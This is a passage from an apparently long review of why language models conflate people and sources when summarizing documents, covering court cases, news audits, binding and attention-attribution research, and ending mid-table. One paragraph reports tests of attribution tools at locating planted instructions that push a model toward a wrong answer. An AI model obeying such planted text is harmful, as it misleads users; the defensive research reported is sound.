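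Whether an error appears in court records also depends on how the operator responds. In the Aachen case, the doctor went to court after Google declined to remove the answer. If a company corrects an error after the first complaint, there is no judgment, and a settlement may end a case before a court examines how the error arose. Court records therefore contain an unusually high share of serious accusations against people and companies with the means to sue.

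A case also does not show how many users saw the error. The Berlin court noted that Google's system writes a new text for every search, so nobody can be certain of reproducing an answer. A screenshot proves that the answer appeared at least once. After the Munich ruling, Google stated that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information", according to Connor. The cases provide no way to check this claim, because they do not include the number of answers Google produced or the number with an error.

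### Audits of answers about news and documents

Audits examine a chosen set of answers, so they can measure how often problems occur. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

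The sourcing figure includes both answers with no link, which might be entirely true, and source misattribution, such as crediting an accurate fact to the wrong broadcaster. A conflated statement with correct links for both of its parts might raise no sourcing problem. The accuracy figure is closer to measuring conflation, but it also includes invented and outdated information. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death, an error that does not require combining two people or events.

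The rate of conflation could even exceed 45%, because the journalists may have missed some false combinations, as the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study may have done. An assessor might also notice a conflation but consider it too minor to count as a significant issue.

A newsroom experiment came closer to multi-document summarization because the researchers controlled the documents. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos collected 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy in the United States. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with user-supplied documents, on questions a reporter might ask. They varied how specific the questions were and how many documents the tools received, then checked the answers sentence by sentence.

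About 40% of the outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini contained at least one hallucination, compared with 13% of those from NotebookLM. Invented names or numbers made up a minority of these errors. More often, the tools described a source in ways that the text did not support, or presented one party's opinion as a general fact. For example, if document A quoted a colleague's view that the valve was dangerous, a summary with this kind of error would state that the valve was dangerous. It would omit the attribution to the colleague, but would not move any detail from one person or event to another.

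Both studies also count whole answers, which makes their rates depend on length. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* sentences is

$$P(\text{at least one error})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error (*p* = 0.02), an answer of ten sentences has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and an answer of thirty sentences has a 45% chance. Two tools with the same error rate per sentence can therefore differ greatly in their share of flawed answers if one writes longer answers. Researchers comparing NotebookLM with the other tools need to account for answer length before attributing the difference to better use of the documents.

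Newer evidence doesn't isolate conflation either. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study which found that AI Overviews regularly include facts that the cited pages do not support. These could be fabricated details, accurate details from uncited pages, or conflations.

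## Experiments inside the network: how facts are tied to entities and sources

Court records and audits contain only a model's finished text, which cannot show whether the model linked the suspension to the right woman. Researchers with access to a network's internal states can look for that link. To test whether the model uses it, they can copy part of a state from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use short artificial texts and models much smaller than the best current ones, so they can help explain how conflation could arise but do not measure how often it does.

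### A shared tag for each pair

A model must bind facts to entities whenever a text describes two things of the same kind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used passages such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model must have linked Bob to Thailand. It cannot have learned this pairing in training, because the next passage may place Bob in France.

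Feng and Steinhardt propose that the network gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. It adds the first tag to the states at "Alice" and "France", and the second to the states at "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's tag. For the *k*-th pair, with entity *e* and attribute *a*, the two states are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

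Here *f* represents the content, such as "France", and *b* is the tag. The tag depends only on *k*, so the first person in a passage gets the same tag whether her name is Alice or Clara.

If this account is right, switching the tags on the two countries should switch which country the model assigns to each person. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many passages, then used it to make that switch. LLaMA 30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. When they also switched the tags on the people, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

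Tags can also be too similar. When the researchers replaced the original tags with ones they chose, the model did well if the two new tags were far apart. If they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two countries.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the network's states that records the order in which a text mentions things. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. When they moved the state for Box Z one step along this direction, Llama 2 7B answered that the box contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. They had in effect induced a small conflation, since the box and the stone both appear in the text and only the link between them is false.

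Neither experiment examined mistakes that models make without interference, so neither shows that similar or displaced tags cause ordinary conflation. The account also gives no obvious reason why similar documents should be easier to confuse, because the tags depend on order, not content.

### Three ways to look up a fact

Order is a poor guide for finding facts in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes three ways a model can look up a fact, using the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie."

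- The positional mechanism goes by place. Asked what Ann loves, the model works out that Ann is in the second clause and returns the food from that clause.
- The lexical mechanism goes by the word in the question. The state at "pie" can carry a record of "Ann", because the name came earlier, so the model can look for the food that carries this record.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer. Asked who loves pie, the model cannot look for a name that carries a record of "pie", because "pie" comes after "Ann". It must first obtain a pointer to "Ann" and then follow it.

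All three normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts that separate them. In one pair, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers ran the model on the second text and copied its state at the last token into the run on the original, at a layer where that state encoded which item to retrieve but not yet the item itself.

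| Mechanism | What the copied state specifies | Match in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | The clause about Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None | No effect on the answer | Tim loves tea | tea |

The model might also have answered "pie" because the copied state already contained the finished answer. To test this, the researchers changed Ann's food in the second text to "cod", which does not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the state held only a pointer, which had no target in the original text.

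The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, with a list of twenty groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. When an answer matched none of the three predictions, it usually came from a group close to the position the copied state specified.

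Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarize the pattern in a formula for the score of each group *i*:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The indices *i*ₚ, *i*ₗ and *i*ᵣ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and its width *σ* grows towards the middle of the list. A group next to *i*ₚ gets exp(−1/(2*σ*²)) times the boost that *i*ₚ gets. For illustration, this is 14% of the boost if *σ* is 0.5 and 95% if *σ* is 3, so in the second case position hardly distinguishes the two groups.

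For Gemma 2 2B, the full formula's probabilities had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

Real documents also contain a lot of text between the facts that matter. When the researchers added filler sentences, up to 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened. Positional information about the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. A long set of documents could therefore weaken both kinds of lookup.

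### What a shared name might do

No entity appeared twice in these lists, so applying the results to the two women named Clara Voss is an inference. Suppose the reports about them are the ninth and tenth of twenty short documents, and the model has just written "Clara Voss" in its summary. The positional mechanism would point to roughly the right place but might also retrieve facts from the neighbouring report. The lexical mechanism would match facts that carry a record of "Clara Voss", and both reports contain such facts.

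A pointer might not distinguish the two women either. In the swap experiment, a pointer to "pie" taken from the second clause of one text led to "pie" in the third clause of another, so it seems to follow the word and not its position. A pointer to "Voss" would then fit both women. The two mechanisms that normally compensate for a vague position would both fail, and only details such as "engineer" or "Lindau" could still select the right report. If a summary introduces the engineer fully and then calls her just "Clara Voss", those details would be missing from the second mention onwards.

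To test this account, researchers could place the same two reports first and last in the set, and then next to each other in the middle. If the account is right, the model should conflate them more often in the middle, and giving one woman a different name should reduce these errors most there.

However, lookup errors are unlikely to explain every conflation. GPT-4 merged answers about namesakes in a fifth of the AmbigDocs questions, although it never had more than five short passages to search. A model could also bind every fact to the right report and still mistakenly judge the two women to be the same person, as a human reader could.

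### Wrong answers with the right link still present

A model that answers wrongly may never have formed the right link, or it may have formed the link and not used it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tried to distinguish these cases in 16 public models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each text contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one noun. The pairings changed every time, so a model could not have learned them in training.

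The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the network's internal state, to identify the right action word. They fitted it on a third of the 600 trials in each run, chose the best layer on another third, and measured its accuracy on the rest. They then looked only at trials the model had got wrong. On these, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6) above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight action words.

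The probe might have detected only which action words were in the text, or which came last, and not which noun each was linked to. To test this, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's output changed with the noun in the question, and its accuracy was 37.1 points above the baseline, so it was detecting information specific to that noun.

Some of the probe's correct answers on failed trials must still be lucky. If it either reads the link or guesses evenly among the eight words, the share of failed trials with a readable link, *s*, satisfies

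$$s+\frac{1-s}{8}=0.321$$

which gives *s* = 0.22. On this rough estimate, the right link was readable in between a fifth and a quarter of the failures. The figure varies greatly between models, and nobody can say which individual failures it covers. It also says little about very accurate models. Two of the 16, including the largest, Qwen2.5 14B, which answered 98% of questions correctly, made too few errors to include.

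To find out whether the link could still affect the answer, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the network's state away from the answer it was about to give and towards the one the probe had read:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\text{probe}}-\mu_{\text{model}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{probe}}-\mu_{\text{model}}\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the state, each *μ* is the average state for one action word, and *α* sets the strength of the push. When the probe and the model agree, the push is zero. The procedure never uses the trial's correct answer.

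They tried this on eight models in a separate set-up, with six pairs and 256 tokens of filler. They measured accuracy among only the six action words in the text, so every error assigned one noun's action to another. This makes the errors closer to conflation. Accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely between models, as the results for six of them show.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers kept |
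|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32% | 75% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 49% | 76% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 47% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 25% | 29% | 86% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89% | 90% | 94% |

Random pushes of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction of the push mattered. But the method also made some correct answers wrong and barely helped the models that were already accurate. It requires access to the network's states and a probe trained on examples with known answers. The task had one-word answers and a rigid format, whereas a summarizer writes whole sentences about facts that no one has listed in advance.

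The probe also did little better than guessing when a later instruction changed a pairing, or when a pairing applied only within part of the text. This fits Guo and colleagues' results, in which their models did poorly with long histories of updates.

Psychologists face a similar question about conjunction errors, which may occur because people never formed the links or because they failed to recall the original items. Behaviour alone rarely shows which failure occurred, but researchers can use a probe to examine a network after it reads and before it answers, and the results suggest that both kinds of failure occur in networks. A successful probe shows that information about the link was there, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the network stored it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

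### How binding arises in training

Nobody programs binding into a language model, so it must develop in training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out what this development depends on. In one task, the network was given a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to complete it, in this case with "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time.

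They tested for binding IDs by switching the tags, much as Feng and Steinhardt had, and counting how often the network then gave the other person's attribute. This happened 23% of the time with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and almost always with larger vocabularies. The rate also fell from 100% to 44% when every token had a fixed role in training as either an entity or an attribute. Networks with little variety in their training data can apparently rely on regularities in particular tokens instead of an abstract tag.

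The architecture mattered much less. A plain network without attention reached 100%, the same as a standard transformer, although the plain network needed about twice as many training steps on a related task with abstract patterns. Attention is therefore not necessary for learning to keep two pairs apart, at least in a text of five tokens. Li and Webb say they do not know how the plain network implements the mechanism, or how such mechanisms develop in large models with far more varied training.

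If variety in training data drives binding, examples with namesakes might help a model keep them apart. Texts about two people with the same name are probably rare in ordinary training data, and in most texts a repeated name refers to one person, so training could teach a model to assume this. Li and Webb did not test repeated names, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Asking a model where an answer came from

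Binding ties a fact to a person, but a model could track which person a fact is about without tracking its source, or the reverse. Existing experiments on source judgments in models mostly test reality monitoring, the ability to tell whether something came from the model itself or from outside.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human word-pair experiment for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. The user either gave the model both words to repeat or gave it only the first and had it make up the second. The model then had to say whether the second word came from the user or from itself.

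When the question came straight after the pair, all six models correctly identified their own words every time. Their accuracy on the user's words ranged from about 50% to 100%. Many of these errors began when the model miscopied the user's word. A model that had substituted its own word was much more likely to name the wrong source.

In a second experiment, the models went through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, labeling the other 62% "from outside." The high score on the user's words therefore partly reflects a tendency to answer "from outside" whatever the source. The models used that label about 15 percentage points more often for the user's words than for their own, on average. Most could barely tell the two sources apart, and Llama 3.3 70B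 was the clear exception. People also tend to mistake imagined words for perceived ones in this kind of task, though they usually score well above chance.

The conversation was supposed to remain in the model's context, so the errors resemble those of a person who can consult the text while answering. But the researchers used the software's default limit on context length. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the context would no longer have included its earliest pairs, and the task would have been closer to recall.

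Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how a model reports whether its answer came from a document or from its own knowledge. They took 155 facts, such as the capital of France, and wrote short documents that stated the fact, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered a question about the fact and then reported the source of their answer. A model might answer "Paris" after reading either a document about Paris or a sentence about snow, but report "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

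A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for later tokens to use. The researchers edited this store after the model had answered but before they asked about the source, to distinguish two ways the model might identify it. If the model checks its answer against the document, editing the document's stored entries should change the source it reports. If it relies on a trace left by answering, editing that trace should change the reported source.

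| Edit made after the answer | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the document, or replace it with a different one | 0% |
| Replace the stored states of the question and answer with those from a run that used the other source | 100% |
| Replace them with states from a run that used the same source | 0% |

The result was the same in all four models. They could quote the replacement document correctly, so they had access to it, but did not use it when reporting the source of their answer. With longer passages from Wikipedia, 97% to 100% of reports still followed the transplanted states.

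This makes the distinction between having a text in view and recalling it less clear. A model with the document in its context can still judge the source from a trace of its earlier processing instead of rereading the document, which is closer to what Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay describe in people. If the same applies to several documents, a summarizer asked afterwards where a detail came from might not check them again.

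Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the answer and the source report were the expected ones before any editing, so their experiment does not measure how often source reports are correct. They also cannot say whether the trace records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it. In the two smaller models, pushing the states in the same direction during answering switched 51% to 71% of answers from the document to the model's own knowledge, and 73% to 85% the other way, so the trace has some connection with use.

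In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish documents a model had probably seen in training from newer ones. They compared the network's states with and without a document in the context, rather than asking the model. Across nine models, their score ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They note that this does not show which source the model used, since a model can read a document in its context even if it also saw that document in training.

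The result has not held up well. A second paper titled *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) used models with published training data, so the researchers knew exactly which documents each model had seen. The score fell to about 0.51. The earlier test had separated older Wikipedia articles from newer ones, and some of its success may have come from other differences between the two sets. The models also differed between the studies, so the comparison is not exact.

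The second paper did find that a model's internal states predict whether it will follow a passage or what it learned in training when the two conflict, for example when the passage says "Rome" and the model has learned "Paris". In a small test with Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the change in the network's state predicted the choice with a score of 0.96. When the sources conflict, researchers can tell from the answer which one the model followed. The reports about the two women named Clara Voss do not conflict, so this method would not work on them.

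### One document against another

None of these studies tests whether a model can tell which of two documents a detail came from. This matters because a model's own words differ in many ways from a user's, and training differs in many ways from context, while two newspaper reports in the same context may differ very little.

The closest experiment uses speech. Song, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, gave two speech models pairs of short utterances. In one pair, one utterance was about a woman's orange backpack and the other about her purple suitcase, and MOSS-Audio chose orange for both. Across 4,096 multiple-choice questions, each about one of the two utterances, MOSS-Audio chose the detail from the other utterance 15% of the time, and MiMo-Audio did so 5% of the time.

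The researchers then used three probes. One identified which utterance the question was about, and the other two identified which answer option belonged to each utterance. All three were right in 79% of MOSS-Audio's errors and 94.5% of MiMo-Audio's. So in most of these errors, the network contained the information needed to choose correctly. These percentages are much higher than in *Legible Failures*, perhaps because there were only two utterances to distinguish.

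Many of the errors depended on the list of options. When Song and colleagues blocked later layers from attending to the irrelevant utterance, MOSS-Audio gave the detail from that utterance in only 2 of 2,048 freely written answers, but in 131 of 2,048 multiple-choice answers. A test of summarizers should therefore include freely written answers. The utterance had already influenced the model's internal states at the question and the options, so later layers' attention to the utterance would not have revealed its influence. Song and colleagues asked only for the fact, not for its source.

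No published test seems to both ask a language model which of two documents a detail came from and correct the answers for guessing. The multinomial model from research on people could guide the design of such a test, because it separates *D*, the chance of detecting a detail, from *d*, the chance of then knowing its source. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of how people remember what they wrote with AI, calls these abilities item memory and source memory.

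The test would give a model two documents, then ask whether a single detail came from A, B or neither. A third of the details would be new but plausible, because only new items reveal how the model guesses. Each remaining detail would appear in document A in half of the pairs and in document B in the other half. Otherwise a model could score well by guessing from the topic, for example by assigning anything about valves to the engineer. Each question would need a fresh copy of the conversation, so that one answer could not influence the next.

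The following invented results show how the calculation would work with 1,000 details of each kind.

| Origin of the detail | Answer "A" | Answer "B" | Answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 922 | 60 | 18 |
| Document B | 89 | 893 | 18 |
| New | 60 | 40 | 900 |

The model calls 10% of the new details old, so *b* = 0.10, and it assigns 60 of those 100 to document A, so *g* = 0.6. It calls 98.2% of the real details old, which gives *D* = (0.982 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.98. If the two documents are equally easy to keep track of, then

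$$d=\frac{P(\text{“A”}\mid A)-P(\text{“A”}\mid B)}{D}=\frac{0.922-0.089}{0.98}=0.85$$

The model names the right document for about 91% of the real details, but it identifies the source without guessing for only 85% of those it detects. Its bias toward document A also makes its accuracy look higher for details from A than for details from B.

A strong model that can see two short documents would probably make almost no errors, so the test would not be informative. The test would need longer documents with more people in them, and a second condition in which a condensed version replaces the originals before the model is questioned. Comparing the two conditions would measure how much the model loses when it can no longer consult the text. Researchers could also run each document pair twice, once with a shared name and once with one of the women renamed, to isolate the effect of the name. Many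 models give almost the same answer each time they receive the same text, so the sample would need many different document pairs rather than repeated questions about a few.

A model can identify the source of every detail correctly and still merge the two women, so the researchers would also ask for a summary of the same documents in a separate run and check whether it attributes the suspension to the engineer. If conflated summaries came mostly from document pairs on which the model also made source errors, better tracking of sources might prevent them. If they were just as common when the model identified the sources correctly, the problem would lie in deciding whether the documents describe one person or two.

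Afendulev and colleagues' method could then show how the model identifies a detail's source. Researchers would put "suspended" in document A in one run and in document B in another, and have the model repeat the detail in each. They would then swap the stored states of that answer between the runs and ask which document the detail came from. If the model named the document from the other run, it would be relying on a trace from its earlier reading. If it named the document that contained the word in the current run, it would be checking the text.

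## Tests of attention as a guide to the source

Attention weights can sometimes show which document a statement came from, without asking the model. Information moves between positions only through attention, so one would expect the word "suspended" to come from the document that gets the most weight while the model writes it. Researchers have tested this by removing passages from the context and measuring how much less likely the same statement becomes. By that standard, a plain average of the weights works for some models and fails for others, and methods that select or weight particular attention heads do better. Even a perfect method would identify only which documents influenced a sentence, not whether they support it.

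### From weights to a score for each document

At position *t*, head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives each earlier token *i* a weight *w*, which is larger the better the token's key matches the query. The simplest score for a document *D* averages this weight over all *L* layers, all *H* heads, every token of the statement *Y* and every token of the document:

$$\text{score}(D)=\frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|\,|D|}\sum_{\ell,h}\;\sum_{t\in Y}\;\sum_{i\in D} w^{\ell h}_{t,i}$$

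Some researchers add up a document's attention weights instead of averaging them, which can change the ranking. Suppose document A has 400 tokens with an average weight of 0.001, and document B has 100 tokens with an average weight of 0.003. Averaging ranks B first, but adding ranks A first, with a total of 0.4 against 0.3.

Both versions count attention weight that has little to do with content. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that the attention a passage receives tends to gather on a few tokens, such as full stops, whatever the passage is about. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the whole sentence, so their method averages the weights of only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage.

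Attention is also spread thinly in long contexts. The weights sum to one, so in a context of 100,000 tokens the average weight is 0.00001, and small irrelevant differences can affect the ranking. Similar passages make this worse because they split the weight between them. If *m* tokens have identical keys, none of them can receive more than 1/*m* of the weight, and Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit for keys that are nearly identical. When they added passages pointing to the same answer while keeping the context length fixed, the largest weight on any relevant token fell. Two reports that both begin with "Clara Voss" might split the weight in this way.

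A subtler problem is that a token in document B may already carry information from document A. Suppose that when a model writes a word of the summary, it puts 60% of its attention on document B and 10% on document A, but 30% of the information at B's tokens came from A in earlier layers. If information mixed in simple proportion, A would have contributed 10% + 18% = 28%, nearly three times its attention weight. Real networks don't mix information so simply, but because a model can only look back, the weights will tend to overstate the contribution of later documents and understate that of earlier ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, acknowledge that attention weights leave out such interactions within the input. They add that a model attends to text relevant to any word it is considering, not just the one it writes.

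### What counts as an explanation

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output before they used attention to trace statements through long documents. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that they could often change the weights without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that the weights did predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines the term.

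Later work mostly avoids the dispute by choosing a causal meaning. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, hold that a passage matters to a statement if removing the passage makes the statement less likely. For a response *R*, a context *C*, a question *Q* and a set of passages *S*, they measure

$$\text{drop}(S)=\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus S,Q)$$

A good attribution method should give its highest scores to the passages whose removal most lowers the probability of the response. To test a single sentence of the response, the researchers hold the earlier part of the response fixed and measure only that sentence's probability.

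Removing passages one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each. ContextCite instead removes a random half of the passages, on average, and repeats this 32 times. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i s_i v_i$$

Here *f*(*v*) is the probability of the statement, *v*ᵢ is 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if not, and *s*ᵢ becomes the passage's score. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

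Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with alternatives, including average attention, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), and summaries of single news articles (CNN DailyMail). ContextCite matched or beat every alternative. Average attention came close with Llama 3 8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini, so a developer would need to check it on a new model before relying on it.

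The removal standard has weaknesses too. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, so both may seem irrelevant. Removal can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In an example from the paper, one sentence says that John lives in Boston, the next that Charlie lives in New York, and the third that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so the test itself shifts the San Francisco visits from one man to the other.

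### One attention head

Averaging over all heads may fail because most of them have other functions. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the few heads that copy an answer out of a passage. They took 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset and had Llama 3 70B write a passage for each. In each passage they replaced the true answer with a false one, for example by placing Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so that a model answering "New York" had to be using the passage. They then ran the model on an unrelated passage and copied the activity of individual heads from that run into the original run. Doing this for about ten heads was enough to bring the average probability of the answer below 5%.

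Among these heads, the researchers chose the one whose attention was most concentrated within the passage. For each word of the answer, their method, AttnAttrib, takes the sentence this head weights most heavily. It then ranks those sentences, without any extra runs. They tested it mainly on Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, with questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and NQ-Swap. On simple HotpotQA questions, its F1 score was about 20% higher than those of the alternatives, which included asking the model for its source and searching for the most similar sentence.

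The scores were lower when an answer depended on several passages. F1 fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step questions for Llama 3 8B, and from 0.57 to 0.36 for Vicuna. On comparison questions, F1 was 0.14 when the model answered just "yes" or "no" and 0.48 when the answer included supporting text. An attention head that specialises in copying has little to attend to when the answer isn't in the passage, and the link between two people in a conflated sentence isn't in any passage either.

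Basu and colleagues also applied a removal test to longer answers, using 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail and a long-answer version of Natural Questions. Removing the sentences AttnAttrib chose changed the probability of the response more than removing those other methods chose. But their measure ignores the direction of the change, so a removal that made the response more likely would also count in the method's favour.

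One of their examples shows that attribution can succeed without revealing a false combination. When asked what formed the folded mountains of Pennsylvania and the high Himalaya, the model wrote of "The Himalayas, including the folded mountains of Pennsylvania". AttnAttrib pointed to a caption about the Appalachians in the eastern United States and a passage on how fold mountains form. When the researchers removed this text, the new answer no longer mentioned the Appalachians, so the method had found text that influenced the answer. But neither passage places Pennsylvania's mountains in Asia, and neither contains any warning that the answer did. The question had also named the two ranges together, and a method that scores only the documents cannot detect any influence from the question.

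### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry kept all the heads but learned how much to rely on each one. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient *θ*:

$$\text{score}(D)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(D)$$

where Attn is the total weight that one head gives to the document, averaged over the tokens of the statement. They adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the effects of real removals, using 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but developers have to do it only once. Scoring a new statement then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas ContextCite needs at least 32 runs.

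The tests of AT2 used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets: CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which pairs each question with several retrieved passages. AT2 did about as well as a method that removes parts of the input many times and fits a separate model for each example. This held even with Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Training AT2 on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. The datasets included summaries of one article and answers based on several documents, but no summaries of several documents.

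The same paper traces DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's answers back to the reasoning the model writes before it responds. A summarizer that reasons first might merge the two women at that stage. The sentence in the summary would then depend mainly on the reasoning, and a tool that scored only the documents could miss where the error began.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on a different task. They planted five misleading texts in a long context and measured what share of each method's five top-ranked passages contained planted text. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The planted texts were instructions to give a wrong answer in the first two rows and passages containing false information in the last two.

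| Dataset | Average attention | AT2 | ContextCite | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over several documents (MuSiQue) | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Meeting transcripts (QMSum) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

AT2 beat average attention on planted instructions but did worse on false passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads that matter may differ between tasks, which would limit the benefit of learning the coefficients once. Their own method, AttnTrace, combines the five-token average with repeated runs on random subsets of the passages, so that similar passages compete less often. The comparison puts ContextCite at a disadvantage because removal handles duplicates badly, and the test includes five passages with the same false answer. The test also measures how well a method finds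 planted text, which can differ from how well it predicts the effect of a removal.

In an experiment closer to conflation, they planted pairs of texts that together produced the wrong answer. AttnTrace included 98% to 99% of these texts in its top five. It therefore seems feasible to find both texts that contributed to a statement, at least when they influence it much more than the surrounding text does.

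### Whether attention can show support

A tool for detecting conflation would have to judge whether a statement is supported, as well as where it came from. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attention using only questions that a model had got wrong without a retrieved passage and right with it. They divided each token's attention by the total for the passage, which reduces the influence of tokens outside it, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting ratios from all heads. The classifier ranked tokens from the right answer above other tokens in the passage more than 99% of the time. Because it was trained only on cases where the model used the passage correctly, this result doesn't show that it could recognize an unsupported statement.

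Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Document Attribution*, did test whether attention shows that a reference supports a claim. They trained a classifier on each of the 12 layers of a very small model, flan-t5-small, and tested it on 84 supported claims and 84 unsupported ones. Eight layers gave F1 scores of about 66% or 67%, well above the 20% the researchers got by asking the model directly. But those classifiers also accepted nearly every unsupported claim. Someone who answered "supported" every time would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so

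$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}=0.67$$

The classifiers had learned essentially nothing about support. A larger model might do better, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it.

### The Clara Voss sentence under removal

The reports about the two women named Clara Voss illustrate a more basic limit of removal tests. Document A describes the engineer who reported the leak, and document B describes the inspector who was suspended. The probabilities below are invented. Each drop is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability with both documents to the probability with one removed.

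| Sentence | Both documents | Without A | Without B | Drop for A | Drop for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
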